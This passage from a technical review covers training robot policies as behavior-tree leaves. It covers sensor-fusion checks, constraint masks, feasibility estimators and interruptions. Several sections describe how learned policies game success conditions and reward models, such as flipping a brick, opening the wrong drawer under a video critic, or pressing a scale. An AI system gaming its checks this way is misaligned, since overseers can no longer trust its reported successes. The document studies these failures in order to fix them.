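*Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) combines separately trained classifiers in the conditions of a behavior tree for a robot that screws caps onto vials and inserts racks. Some classifiers were much less accurate on the robot than in testing. The touch classifier that checked whether a cap was tight fell from 98.3% to 76%. The researchers staged these trials, partly by adding small position errors, so the drop shows how much accuracy depends on the cases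 tested, but not how often such cases arise in normal work.

| Check | Single sensors on the robot | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in position | Force 96%, vision 88%, touch 82% | 94% |
| Cap tight | Force 94%, touch 76% | 100% |
| Rack aligned | Vision 95%, depth 80% | 95% |
| Rack inserted | Force 94%, vision 90% | 91% |

Fakhruldeen and colleagues report that combining sensors improved results, but they compare the combination with the average of the single sensors. It beat the best single sensor in only one of the four checks, by three errors in 50 trials. The voting rule may be part of the reason. It adds up the weights of the sensors that report success and requires a total of at least 0.5. (The printed formula also divides by the number of sensors, which must be a mistake, because a check with three sensors could then never succeed.) With two sensors of unequal weight, the result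 always matches the sensor with the larger weight, so the other cannot correct its errors. The sensors' errors are also probably not independent, because vision and touch both had trouble when the cap was almost in the right place. In 25 complete capping runs, the tree twice returned success before the vial was sealed, which could expose people to toxic chemicals.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could change a doubtful result to "unknown" and make the robot look again or call for help. This is useful when the lens is dirty or an object is unlike anything in the training data. It would probably not have flagged Wake and colleagues' stained cup, which was an ordinary object in plain view.

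## Success conditions as rewards, and how they are gamed

A detector's mistakes matter more when it also supplies the reward, because training then favors any behavior that makes the detector return Success. Rewarding Success is still the most direct way to train a leaf, because the tree already contains the test for it.

Kartašev and colleagues give a policy 1,000 points when its postcondition becomes true and take away 0.1 points for each step before that. The episode ends at success, so a policy that succeeds at step T collects

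1000 − 0.1(T − 1)

before discounting. A hundred extra steps cost only 10 points. Discounting adds more pressure to hurry: with γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth 605 points after 50 steps and 221 after 150. Nothing in the formula depends on how the policy made the condition true. Kartašev and colleagues use this reward as a baseline, which they improve with penalties for breaking conditions that the rest of the tree needs.

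Pereira and Engel's learning action node is an early form of the same idea. In their experiment, a simulated agent meets three types of fire and carries three extinguishers, each of which works on one type. The node receives +10 if the agent puts the fire out and −10 otherwise. The reward depends on whether the fire is actually out in the simulation, so the agent can earn it only by doing what the designers wanted. A robot's success conditions rarely match their subgoals this closely.

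Such rewards suit a single leaf better than a whole task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the arm learned to grasp a brick and to stack one it already held. When it had to do both in one episode, it learned nothing from the same kind of reward, because random movements almost never produced a stack. A tree separates grasping from stacking from the start.

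### Four ways to satisfy a condition without doing the job

A policy games a success condition if the condition returns Success while the designer's subgoal is unmet. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward. It can also happen with accurate sensors, because the condition as written may leave out part of what the designer meant. The table shows four versions of *Item placed?* for the warehouse robot, each with a different weakness.

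| Weakness | *Item placed?* succeeds when | What a policy could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits something wanted | The box is within 5 cm of its spot | Hold the box there without letting go | Also require the box to be upright, on the floor and free of the suction cup |
| Reads a sensor that can be fooled | A scale under the spot shows at least 2 kg | Press on the scale with the arm | Also check the box's position with a camera |
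| Holds only for an instant | The box is on the floor within 5 cm of its spot and free of the cup | Slide the box across the spot | Require the box to stay there for a second |
| Ignores side effects | The box has rested on its spot for a second | Drop the box from a height, or knock other boxes over | Also limit the hardest impact and the movement of other boxes |

Omissions in a success condition are easy to repair once somebody has noticed them. *HANDFUL* (2026) trains a robot hand to do a second job while it holds an object. It counts a push as successful only if the pushed block is within 0.03 m and 0.5 radians of its goal and the hand still holds the first object. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) counts a grasp as successful only if the robot holds the object named in the instruction at the end of the episode, and separately records how often the robot grasps any object.

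A second sensor helps only if the same behavior can't cause a false reading on both. In simulation, the designer can avoid the problem by computing the reward from the true position of the box, so that the policy gains nothing by pressing on the scale. This works even if the finished tree will have to rely on the scale.

A success condition may hold only for an instant. For example, a box that slides across a 10 cm zone at 1 m/s is inside it for 0.1 seconds, or one tick. If the episode ends at that tick, training never includes the box sliding out again. Requiring the box to stay in the zone for a full second removes this loophole, but the tree then needs a timer, which becomes part of the state x.

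Side effects are harder to catch because two runs can end in the same state after very different events. Suppose the robot holds the box half a meter above its spot. Lowering it at 0.25 m/s takes 20 ticks. Dropping it takes about three, and the box hits the floor at 3.1 m/s. With γ = 0.99, the 17 extra ticks make the discounted reward for lowering the box 16% smaller than for dropping it. A test of the final position cannot correct this, so the state must also include a record of the impact.

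Rietz and colleagues mention this behavior as an illustration but do not report having seen it. When they restricted their policies' actions only after training, timeouts rose from 3% to 31% of episodes. As a possible reason, they write that a Place controller "might learn" to drop the item from an unsafe height, which the restriction then forbids. Their Place reward was based on each reduction in the box's distance from its placing position, minus a small time penalty, rather than on the success condition itself. This reward would also slightly favor dropping the box, provided it did not bounce away, because a dropped box covers the same distance as a lowered one in less time.

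### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues observed gaming while they were designing rewards for a stacking task. To help their arm learn the whole task, they added a reward of 0.25 for grasping the brick. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. The agent learned to flip the brick instead, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. A point on the underside, for instance, rises when the brick turns over, even if the arm hasn't picked it up.

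The height test was a proxy for what Popov and colleagues wanted, a brick held by the fingers. Testing the height of the brick's lowest point, or whether the fingers were touching the brick, would have been a closer proxy. The paper describes the flip in half a sentence and the video shows it, but neither reports how often it happened, so this is evidence that such behavior can arise but not that it is common.

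### Learned success detectors under training

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behavior, reports that researchers had shown language models, but not robot policies, learning to satisfy a final-state test without doing the task. The flipped brick is arguably an older counterexample. Better evidence came a month after the survey, when *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported a controlled study with robots.

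Luo and colleagues instructed a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from the video model presented in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which estimates from camera images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. For comparison, they also trained policies using the simulator's record of the drawers for the reward instead. In a wrong-drawer failure, the robot opens the upper drawer further and does not open the middle one far enough.

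| Reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer's progress estimate, with its success test ending the episode | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| True state of the drawers | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policies trained on Robometer's success estimate still had the fault on a real arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the true state. In the version closest to a behavior tree, a success test ends the episode. In a separate set of drawer runs, that test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes.

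An engineer could easily have missed this, because the success rate went up and Robometer looked accurate at the start. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, this fell to 54%, barely above chance. But these were only about a sixth of all failures, and Robometer easily distinguished most of the others from successes. During training, the average Robometer score rose more than twice as much for the policies trained on it as for those trained on the true state, although the latter ended up with more real successes.

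### Why a good enough condition stops being good enough

With a hand-written controller, the success condition only determines when to stop. The engineer has already designed the motion to lower the box gently onto its spot, so the motion meets the requirements that the condition omits. A policy trained on the condition alone gets no training signal about those requirements.

Training also changes how often the condition is wrong. Many methods penalize a policy for departing from its initial behavior. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best new policy gives each run τ a probability proportional to

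π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀(τ) is the run's initial probability and r(τ) its reward. Suppose a policy starts with 10% real successes, 2% false ones and 88% plain failures, and the condition pays the same for both kinds of success. As the penalty gets weaker, both grow by the same factor until the failures are gone. The policy then has 83% real successes and 17% false ones. A hand-written controller with the same 2% would have stayed at 2%. If false successes are also quicker, or the condition accepts them more reliably, their share grows further.

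Wan and colleagues require only good average accuracy from a score used to rank finished runs that nobody optimized against it. They require a training reward to have "no exploitable region", because training pushes the policy toward inputs where the reward is wrong. For the same reason, a conformal threshold loses its guarantee when the policy trains against the detector.

Luo and colleagues turn the formula into a check that an engineer can make before training. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the runs it competes with. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures initially scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all runs, so the check predicts that they will increase. Someone has to label 120 to 512 runs of the initial policy, while full training takes 5,040 runs. The prediction was right in all nine of their studies,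 and they had made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a stacking task, the check predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and this failure rose from 20% to 69% of runs. In two other arrangements, it predicted no increase. However, the check can cover only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label, so it can't predict brick flipping if the initial policy has never flipped a brick.

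Their repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated run, the software puts every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. In the stacking arrangement that had the problem, wrong stacks fell to zero and successes rose from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed in the drawer task because good runs also nudge the other drawers. A condition against side effects therefore has to allow small ones, and this repair needs a simulator that can reset objects.

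### What dense rewards add

A success reward gives no guidance until the first success. A dense reward is also given for progress, such as bringing the box closer to its spot. In Popov and colleagues' full task, adding a reward for grasping taught the arm to grasp, but slowly. A further reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still did not learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when Popov and colleagues also rewarded smaller distances, including the distance between the held brick and its place on the other one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a dense reward to train one robot model and a sparse reward to train another. The sparse reward is 0.2 for a successful grasp and 1 for a successful placement.

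Each additional reward is another condition that a policy can game. One of Popov and colleagues' agents held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain, the reward is 0.25 per step for holding the brick and 1 per step for a finished stack, and a failed attempt to stack earns nothing. Holding on earns 25. An attempt that takes 10 unrewarded steps earns 90 if it works, so attempting is better only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time, which is unlikely early in training. Rewarding each grasp once, rather than at every step, avoids this, but the designer must prevent the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly. Otherwise, at 0.2 per grasp, picking up and dropping the box five times would earn as much as placing it.

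Paying for changes in distance is safer than paying for being close, because a robot that moves away again loses what it gained. With discounting, the loss is slightly smaller than the gain if it comes later. The designer can correct for this with a function Φ that rises toward the goal and is set to zero when the episode ends. The extra reward for a step from x to x′ is

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Over a whole episode these rewards add up to −Φ(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state, whatever the policy does. They can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, so if the best policy under the success condition is to press on the scale, it remains the best with these rewards added.

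Dense rewards can also distort behavior without producing a false success. In *Push Smarter, Not Harder* (2025), a robot that pushes boxes into a receptacle was originally rewarded for the combined progress of all boxes. The robot tended to gather the boxes in a corner and then push them along the walls as a group, which was inefficient, so the reward was changed.

Popov and colleagues found that the plain success reward was enough to learn the full task, without dense rewards, when they started episodes at random points along successful runs of an earlier controller. The earlier leaves of a behavior tree can similarly bring the robot to states from which to train a later leaf.

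### Whether the next node catches a false success

In a backward-chained tree, the next node's precondition check usually won't detect a false success by the previous leaf, because it is the same test that the leaf has just passed. In Kartašev and colleagues' table of actions, *Close to cow* is the postcondition of *Chase cow* and a precondition of *Kill cow*, so a state that wrongly passes the test as a postcondition also passes it as a precondition on the same tick.

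A success condition that holds at the end of one action may fail once the next begins. Suppose *Have item?* reads the pressure in the suction cup, and the *Grasp* policy has learned to satisfy it by pressing the cup against a smooth shelf. When *Move to goal* drives the robot away, the cup comes off the shelf, *Have item?* fails and control returns to *Grasp*. The policy has already been rewarded for pressing the cup against the shelf, so it will probably do so again, leaving the robot in a loop. The designer could prevent this by rewarding the grasp only if *Have item?* still succeeds after the arm has moved away from the shelf.

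The conditions miss some faults. Popov and colleagues also saw grasps that were unsuitable for stacking. In a tree, *Have item?* would correctly succeed, and the fault would appear only when the stacking leaf failed. The last leaf has no successor, so no later condition can catch a false Success from *Item placed?*.

Liang and colleagues used a real robot arm to test a setup much like a behavior tree. A single reward model scored the robot's progress to provide the policy's reward, and also determined when the first stage of a task had succeeded and the second could begin. With RoboReward, an earlier model that often gave its highest score for picking up the wrong object, the success rate was still 20% after training. With Robometer, it rose from 20% to 70%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and the experiment does not separate the effects of bad rewards and moving on too early. But it does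 show that having a second stage is not enough to correct a reward model that controls both the rewards and the switch between stages.

It would be more useful to check the next node's precondition with a different detector from the one that rewarded the leaf. Wan and colleagues similarly recommend scoring policies with detectors that were not used to train them. If a policy gains 40 percentage points on the training detector but 10 on the others, only a quarter of the gain is confirmed. The reward and precondition detectors must not share a weakness, though, and different models often may. When Luo and colleagues replaced Robometer with RoboReward in the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points, about as much as with Robometer.

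## Keeping one leaf from undoing another's work

A leaf can achieve its subgoal without gaming its success condition and still keep the tree from finishing. Rietz and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional simulation with two learned controllers, where the agent has to reach a goal while staying out of an unsafe region.

```
Sequence
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ Safe?
│  └─ Safety controller
└─ Goal controller
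```

Suppose the agent is just below the unsafe region and the goal is above it. The goal controller drives the agent up into the region, *Safe?* fails, and the safety controller drives it back down. Once the agent is out, the goal controller takes over and drives it up again. The agent never reaches the goal, even though each controller does well on its own reward.

The convergence theorem rules out such loops if each leaf stays within its convergence set. To train leaves that do this, Kartašev and colleagues penalize violations of a similar requirement, and Rietz and colleagues enforce it by limiting the policy's actions.

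### Finding the conditions a leaf must preserve

An engineer can identify an action's active constraint conditions from the tree. Here is the tree Kartašev and colleagues use for their hungry game agent, with the apple-picking branch omitted. The brackets contain the actions that restore a failed condition.

```
Sequence
├─ Safe from fire?      [Escape from fire]
├─ Safe from hostiles?  [Defeat hostile]
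└─ Fallback
   ├─ Not hungry?
   └─ Sequence
      ├─ Fallback
      │  ├─ Has food?
      │  └─ Sequence
      │     ├─ Has sword?  [Craft sword]
      │     ├─ Fallback
      │     │  ├─ Close to cow?
      │     │  └─ Sequence: Can see cow? → Chase cow
      │     └─ Kill cow
      └─ Eat
```

The active constraint conditions of *Chase cow* come from the sequence nodes between it and the root. A tick reaches *Chase cow* only if the earlier conditions in those sequences succeed: *Can see cow?*, *Has sword?*, *Safe from hostiles?* and *Safe from fire?*. Earlier conditions under fallback nodes, such as *Has food?*, don't count because they have to fail. The definition also excludes *Can see cow?* because it is the action's own precondition, which leaves the other three. *Defeat hostile* has only one active constraint condition, *Safe from fire?*.

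The list of active constraint conditions depends on the order of the preconditions. In the table of actions, *Kill cow* lists *Close to cow* before the sword. If the tree kept that order, the agent would chase the cow before it had a sword, and *Has sword?* would no longer be on the list for *Chase cow*. *Close to cow?* would instead be on the list for *Craft sword*, so the agent would have to keep the cow nearby while making the sword, which is harder than keeping a sword during a chase.

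A penalty for breaking active constraint conditions can also cause trouble because it leaves out an action's own preconditions. If the agent loses sight of the cow, control goes back to *Search for cow*, but the penalty does not apply. In the warehouse tree, *Have item?* is a precondition of *Move to goal*, so the penalty would not discourage the policy from dropping the box. If an engineer built the tree by backward chaining, *Have item?* could come before a subtree that achieves *At goal?*, and would then be an active constraint condition of *Move to goal*. For a hand-built tree like the warehouse tree, the engineer should therefore also penalize breaking a leaf's own preconditions, except where success requires it, as when *Place* lets go of the box.

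### Penalties and early endings

Kartašev and colleagues keep the reward of 1,000 for achieving the postcondition and −0.1 for any other step, but replace the −0.1 with a value M when the step breaks an active constraint condition.

They also try ending the training episode at a violation. In the finished tree, a violation takes control away from the action, so an episode that continues past one trains the policy on situations in which it would not be running. After the episode ends, the game continues without a reset while the rest of the tree repairs the violation, and then a new episode starts from wherever the agent is.

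They trained policies for *Defeat hostile* and *Chase cow* for 2 million steps each in Project Malmö, a research platform built on Minecraft. They ran the whole tree for 1,000 episodes in each of two scenarios. In the first, the agent starts near a hostile character and is not hungry, so it only has to deal with that character. In the second, it starts hungry but safe, and has to get food.

| Training | M | Ends at violation | Fight: episodes with violations | Fight: steps | Food: episodes with violations | Food: steps |
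|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition only | 0 | No | 20.8% | 446 | 100% | 952 |
| Penalty | −10 | No | 5.6% | 422 | 18.6% | 303 |
| Early ending | 0 | Yes | 3.4% | 437 | 1.1% | 184 |
| Both | −1000 | Yes | 2.9% | 460 | 0% | 176 |

In the fight, the change in training made violations much rarer but did not make the agent faster. The policies with the fewest violations were about 3% slower than those trained on the postcondition alone. In the search for food, the same change made the agent more than five times as fast.

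The paper is inconsistent about which condition the agent broke in the second scenario. The footnote to the results lists *Safe from fire*, but the text attributes the delay to breaking *Safe from hostiles*, which starts a fight. The text is probably right, because the agent trained only on the postcondition spent 790 of its 952 steps in violation, and it could have stepped out of a fire much sooner. The footnote looks like a copy of the one for the first scenario.

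Subtracting the steps in violation from the total leaves 162, 169, 177 and 176 steps for the four versions, so nearly all the improvement came from avoiding violations, and the chase got no faster. In episodes with a violation, the agent spent about 610 to 790 steps in violation in the search for food, but only 5 to 10 in the fight. Preventing violations in a further 18% of fights therefore saves only about two steps on average. No agent got stuck in an endless loop in the second scenario, since all of them eventually defeated the hostile. Where a loop is possible, even a violation that takes only a few steps to repair can keep the agent from finishing.

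A penalty alone may be too small to outweigh the benefit of a shortcut. Suppose the agent can reach the cow in 50 steps by passing close to a hostile for three of them, or in 60 steps by going around. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth 605 points after 50 steps and 547 after 60. Three violations subtract at most 30 points, so the shortcut still has the higher return. In the finished tree, the first of those three steps would hand control to *Defeat hostile*, and the agent might spend hundreds of steps fighting. Kartašev and colleagues warn that a much larger penalty could make training unstable if the policy received it at every step in violation. Ending the episode allows a penalty of 1,000 because the policy receives it only once.

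If ending an episode early carries no penalty, an agent that is unlikely to earn the bonus may be better off ending it. Kartašev and colleagues write that such an ending is always bad for the agent, because it can no longer earn the bonus. But with γ = 0.99, an agent that wanders around indefinitely loses 10 points in total, while one that walks into a fire loses nothing if M = 0. If a successful chase takes 150 steps, continuing is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 4.5% of the time. A trained policy should easily manage that, but a new one may not. Their definition of the reward avoids the problem by requiring M to be below −0.1, but two of the four versions they tested do not follow it.

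### From penalties to allowed actions

The policy has to break a condition during training to experience the penalty, and it can still break the condition afterward, however large the penalty is. Before the policy chooses an action, a progress constraint removes those that could undo earlier progress. Rietz and colleagues take the set of states that each leaf i must preserve, the convergence set Cᵢ, from the general convergence theorem.

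The convergence set includes the success region of the whole tree, and so the states in which the object is at its goal. This allows the last leaf, a placing action, to release the object there. In a table of design requirements, Ögren and Sprague list *Holding object* as the condition that a placing action must keep true. Taken literally, the robot could never let go under that condition.

Blocking only the actions that leave Cᵢ immediately is not enough, because other actions can make leaving it unavoidable. Rietz and colleagues' two-dimensional simulation includes a slope next to the unsafe region, where the agent's actions have no effect and it slides into the region. The slope itself counts as safe, so a check of only the next state would let the agent step onto it and would detect the danger too late.

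The constraint therefore has to exclude every state from which the agent cannot avoid leaving Cᵢ. Rietz and colleagues describe the slope as outside the goal controller's convergence set. By the theorem's definition it is inside, since *Safe?* still succeeds there, but no controller can keep the agent in the set once it is on the slope. The policy has to keep the agent within the largest part of Cᵢ in which some controller can stay forever, which Hsu and colleagues call a controlled-invariant set.

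### Learning which actions are feasible

To find this smaller set, Rietz and colleagues train a feasibility estimator, a neural network Qᵢ(x, u) that estimates whether the robot can stay in Cᵢ after taking action u in state x. Let lᵢ(x) be 1 inside Cᵢ and 0 outside. If action u leads to state x′, the estimator should satisfy

Qᵢ(x, u) = (1 − γ) lᵢ(x) + γ min{ lᵢ(x), max Qᵢ(x′, u′) },

where the maximum is over the next actions u′. An ordinary value function adds up rewards. Here the minimum makes one future state outside the set count against the action, however good the other states are, and the maximum assumes that the robot will choose its later actions as well as possible.

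The equation comes from *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019). Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a branch of control theory, calculates the states from which a system can stay safe. Without the discount factor γ, the equation would have several solutions, including an estimator that returned 0 for every state and action, which would leave the robot with no allowed actions. With γ below 1, each update brings any two estimates closer together by at least a factor of γ, so there is only one solution.

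For an action after which the robot will leave the set in k steps whatever it does next, this solution is

1 − γᵏ,

counting the action itself as the first step. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies a related method to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. The value is then the chance that the episode ends before the violation. For an action that lets the robot stay in the set forever, it is 1.

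Suppose the slide down the slope takes 10 steps and γ is 0.99. Stepping onto the slope then has a value of about 0.1, and moving away from it has a value of 1. A mask that removes actions valued below 0.5 would keep the agent off the slope. But if the slide took 100 steps, stepping onto the slope would have a value of 0.63, and the mask would allow it. With this threshold, the mask only blocks slides of up to 68 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 extends this to 692 steps, and the estimate approaches the true answer as γ approaches 1.

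### Training in task order

Rietz and colleagues train the leaves in the order the leaves run. For each leaf, they first train the estimator on all the transitions collected so far. They then train the policy with the mask on and add its transitions to the data for the next estimator. The warehouse robot uses the same Move policy twice, so that policy's mask depends on which leaf is active. While the robot is carrying the box to the goal, the mask must keep it from letting go.

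The estimator does not depend on the policy that later uses it, so it can learn from data collected by any controller. In the two-dimensional simulation, transitions from training the safety controller were enough to train the estimator for the goal controller. In the warehouse, even the first leaf has to avoid the forklift, so Rietz and colleagues used 5 million transitions from an unconstrained policy to train the first estimator. This added only 5% to the 100 million transitions they used for the Move policy.

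The goal controller never entered the unsafe region during its own training, but agents in the earlier data had. Without that data, the estimator could not have learned that the slope leads there. Entering the region does no harm in a simulator. On a real robot, the engineer would have to get such data some other way, for example from a model.

In five training runs with different random seeds, the goal controller learned its task after roughly 100,000 steps with the mask and roughly a million with a penalty. Without either, it got stuck in the loop described above. A single policy trained without a tree reached the goal by driving through the unsafe region. It received a reward of −1 per step for each subtask not yet achieved, so a shortcut with 10 unsafe steps would lose less reward than a detour of 20 steps. In the warehouse, Place needed about 13 million transitions with the mask and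 22 million without, because the mask removed the many combinations of wheel, arm and suction commands that would have released the box.

### What happened in the warehouse

Rietz and colleagues then tested the complete warehouse tree for 1,000 episodes in a layout not used in training. The last two columns show how many episodes had at least one violation of *Have item?* or *Safe from forklift?*.

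| Training | Completed | Timed out | Failed | Item violations | Forklift violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78% | 3% | 19% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No constraint, mask added later | 44% | 31% | 25% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalty | 83% | 1% | 16% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalty, mask added later | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Mask during training | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 19.3% |

The unconstrained robot often dropped its box and had to go back for it. Adding the mask after training almost eliminated the drops but reduced the completion rate from 78% to 44%, because the policies had learned to rely on actions that the mask removed. Successful episodes also took longer, averaging about 2,780 steps instead of 1,190. With the mask on during training, the average fell to about 1,010 steps.

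It seems that a policy must learn to do its job without the forbidden actions, whether through a mask or a penalty. Rietz and colleagues conclude that the constraints must be part of training. This is too strong as a general rule, because the policies trained with penalties lost only one percentage point when the mask was added later. They had already learned to hold on to the box most of the time, so the mask probably removed few actions they relied on. *CBF-RL* (2025) also brings the constraints into training, using control barrier functions to filter the policy's actions.

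A policy trained with the mask may still need it after training, because the policy never tries the forbidden actions and so receives no signal that they are bad. Phan and colleagues found that when every dangerous action was replaced during training, the policies kept proposing such actions after the protection was removed. Rietz and colleagues do not report how their policies perform without the mask, but there is no obvious reason they would avoid the same problem.

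The mask also rules out undoing progress on purpose. A robot with a poor grip on its box might do better to put it down and pick it up again, but the progress constraint forbids this because putting the box down returns control to an earlier leaf. Potteiger and colleagues, who take lists of allowed actions directly from the leaves of a tree, found a similar, small drawback. When an arm had to move a block to one of two targets, the policy without these lists sometimes had the higher success rate. But in their hardest task, which involved finding a key in one of six rooms, the lists raised average success from at most 70% to at least 80%.

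### Why the forklift check still failed

Even with the mask on during training, the robot violated *Safe from forklift?* in 19.3% of episodes. That rate is much better than 37.7%, but far from the invariance the theorem requires. Since only 7% of episodes failed and none timed out, at least 12% included a violation and still ended in success.

In some of these episodes, the forklift may have been too fast for the robot to get away. In others, a safe action may have been available but the estimator misjudged it. The published figures do not separate these cases. An engineer could tell them apart by resetting the simulator to shortly before each violation and searching for actions that avoid it.

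The estimator may also underestimate rare dangers because it averages over outcomes. Suppose that after a certain action, the forklift turns toward the robot in 10% of cases, making a collision unavoidable within a step or two, and otherwise drives past. The action's value is about 0.9, so a mask with a threshold of 0.5 allows it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more cautious formulation, in which a disturbance works against the controller and the value reflects the worst case. The engineer would have to specify which movements the forklift can make, because allowing any movement would probably leave the robot with no allowed actions.

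### Why a learned estimate is not a proof

The convergence theorem requires that a system starting from any state in the set stay in the set. In the warehouse test, the robot dropped its box in none of 1,000 episodes, but the drop rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per episode, at 95% confidence, and it could be higher in a different warehouse.

The equation itself provides a way to bound the estimator's error, but the bound is hard to use. If the two sides of the equation differ by at most ε for every state and action, the estimate is within

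ε/(1 − γ)

of the correct solution. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1. This is useless, because all the values lie between 0 and 1. Reducing ε to 0.001 brings the bound down to 0.1, but raising γ to 0.999 to look further ahead brings it back to 1. Training also minimizes the average squared difference over the transitions in the data, which says little about the largest difference over all possible ones. In a part of the warehouse that no earlier policy visited, the difference could be large without affecting the training loss at all. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the data from ordinary exploration may be insufficient.

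The maximum in the equation biases value estimates upward. When a violation is imminent, all 6,250 actions should have values near 0. But if the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.38, and the equation passes this value back to the action that led to that state. Similar actions probably have similar errors, which would make the effect smaller, but a single overrated action is enough to make a dangerous state look safer than it is.

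For small systems, researchers can compare the learned values with a numerical solution, as *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does on a classical benchmark. The computation needed for a numerical solution grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with ten points for each of the warehouse robot's 37 observed numbers would have 10³⁷ cells. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives a discounted equation whose solution keeps the exact boundary between states that can and cannot meet the requirement. But reinforcement learning only approximates that solution from samples, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a good estimate takes many samples.

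A perfect estimator would establish only one of the theorem's two main premises. The other is that each leaf exits its operating region within a bounded time. A mask can make this harder to satisfy, as the 31% of episodes that timed out show. For example, a robot that stands still with the box in its suction cup may satisfy every progress constraint indefinitely.

Rietz and colleagues point out that an engineer can derive some constraints from a model and apply them directly, without a learned estimate, and can mix them with learned constraints. For example, the engineer could keep the robot from letting go of its box on the way to the goal by removing every command that switches off the suction while *Move to goal* is active. This rule works for any policy and needs no training data, although a hard knock against a shelf could still dislodge the box.

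## Interruption, oscillation and unfamiliar starting states

Even if a leaf never undoes earlier progress, the tree can take control away from it at any tick, which is called preemption. Ögren and Sprague write that an action may be stopped because it succeeds, because it fails, or because an outside event makes it inappropriate. A robot grasping an object might have to stop because another agent has already put the object in its place, someone has moved it away, or the fire alarm has gone off. A policy trained on uninterrupted grasps has no experience of these events, and it may later have to resume from a state it has never seen.

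### What happens to a policy when its ticks stop

In *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics*, Colledanchise and Natale (2021) distinguish two ways to run an action. A synchronous action does a small piece of work at each tick, so it stops by itself when the ticks stop. An asynchronous action runs in its own thread while the tree only checks its status, so it needs a halting routine that brings the robot to a stable state. For example, a two-legged robot should put both feet on the ground before it stops walking.

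A network that turns each observation into one motor command is synchronous, but this doesn't make it safe to interrupt. If the tree stops a walking policy in mid-step, the next leaf starts with the robot's foot in the air. A halting routine avoids this but takes time, and the libraries that Colledanchise and Natale cite wait for it to finish before the tree continues. If the routine takes half a second, the tree cannot react to anything else during that time.

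A recurrent network also carries a memory from one tick to the next. Suppose a policy estimates the forklift's speed from its last ten observations, which cover one second, and then another leaf takes control for three seconds. If the software clears the memory, the policy lacks the observations it needs for a full estimate during its first second back in control. If the software freezes the memory, the policy resumes with observations that are three seconds old, and at 2 m/s the forklift may have moved 6 m since then. The software can keep the memory current by updating it while the other leaf drives, but the memory then reflects commands that the policy didn't give, which will be unfamiliar unless training included interruptions.

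### Interruptions in the training data

Interruptions can also corrupt the data that a policy learns from. This happened in a tree that plays full matches in Google Research Football, a soccer simulator. One leaf controlled several players through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each player has its own network and all the networks learn from a shared reward. A hand-written leaf for defending the penalty area had higher priority and could take control of some of these players. When it did, the learning leaf kept computing actions for them, and the training software stored those actions as if the players had carried them out.

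The designers' remedy was a mask δᵢ, which is 0 while a higher-priority leaf controls player i and 1 otherwise. They multiplied each player's Q-value by the mask before combining the values into an estimate for the team. In the simpler of their two main learning methods, the estimate is a sum,

Q = δ₁Q₁ + δ₂Q₂ + … + δₙQₙ,

so a borrowed player's unused action no longer affects the update. Compared with the hand-written tree, this method improved the win rate by an average of 1.7% without the mask and 2.8% with it. For the other method, the figures were 3.6% and 4.6%. The mask had a much larger effect on the training reward, which at least doubled in one case, so the reward was a poor guide to how many more matches the team would win.

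The designers also added a small bonus to interrupted steps that would otherwise have earned nothing. This could teach the players to cause interruptions, perhaps by letting the opponents come closer to the goal. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead requires that interruptions not affect how agents update the reward they expect from an action. For agents that learn independently and can detect interruptions, it guarantees this by removing certain observations from the data. Interruptions are easy to detect in a behavior tree because the software tracks which leaf has control at each tick.

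Some interruptions should count against a leaf, though. A driving policy that approaches the forklift until a guard takes over has caused the interruption, so a penalty is useful. The grasping policy has no influence on the fire alarm, so it has nothing to learn from that interruption. The engineer therefore has to decide which interruptions count against a leaf.

### The states a leaf really starts from

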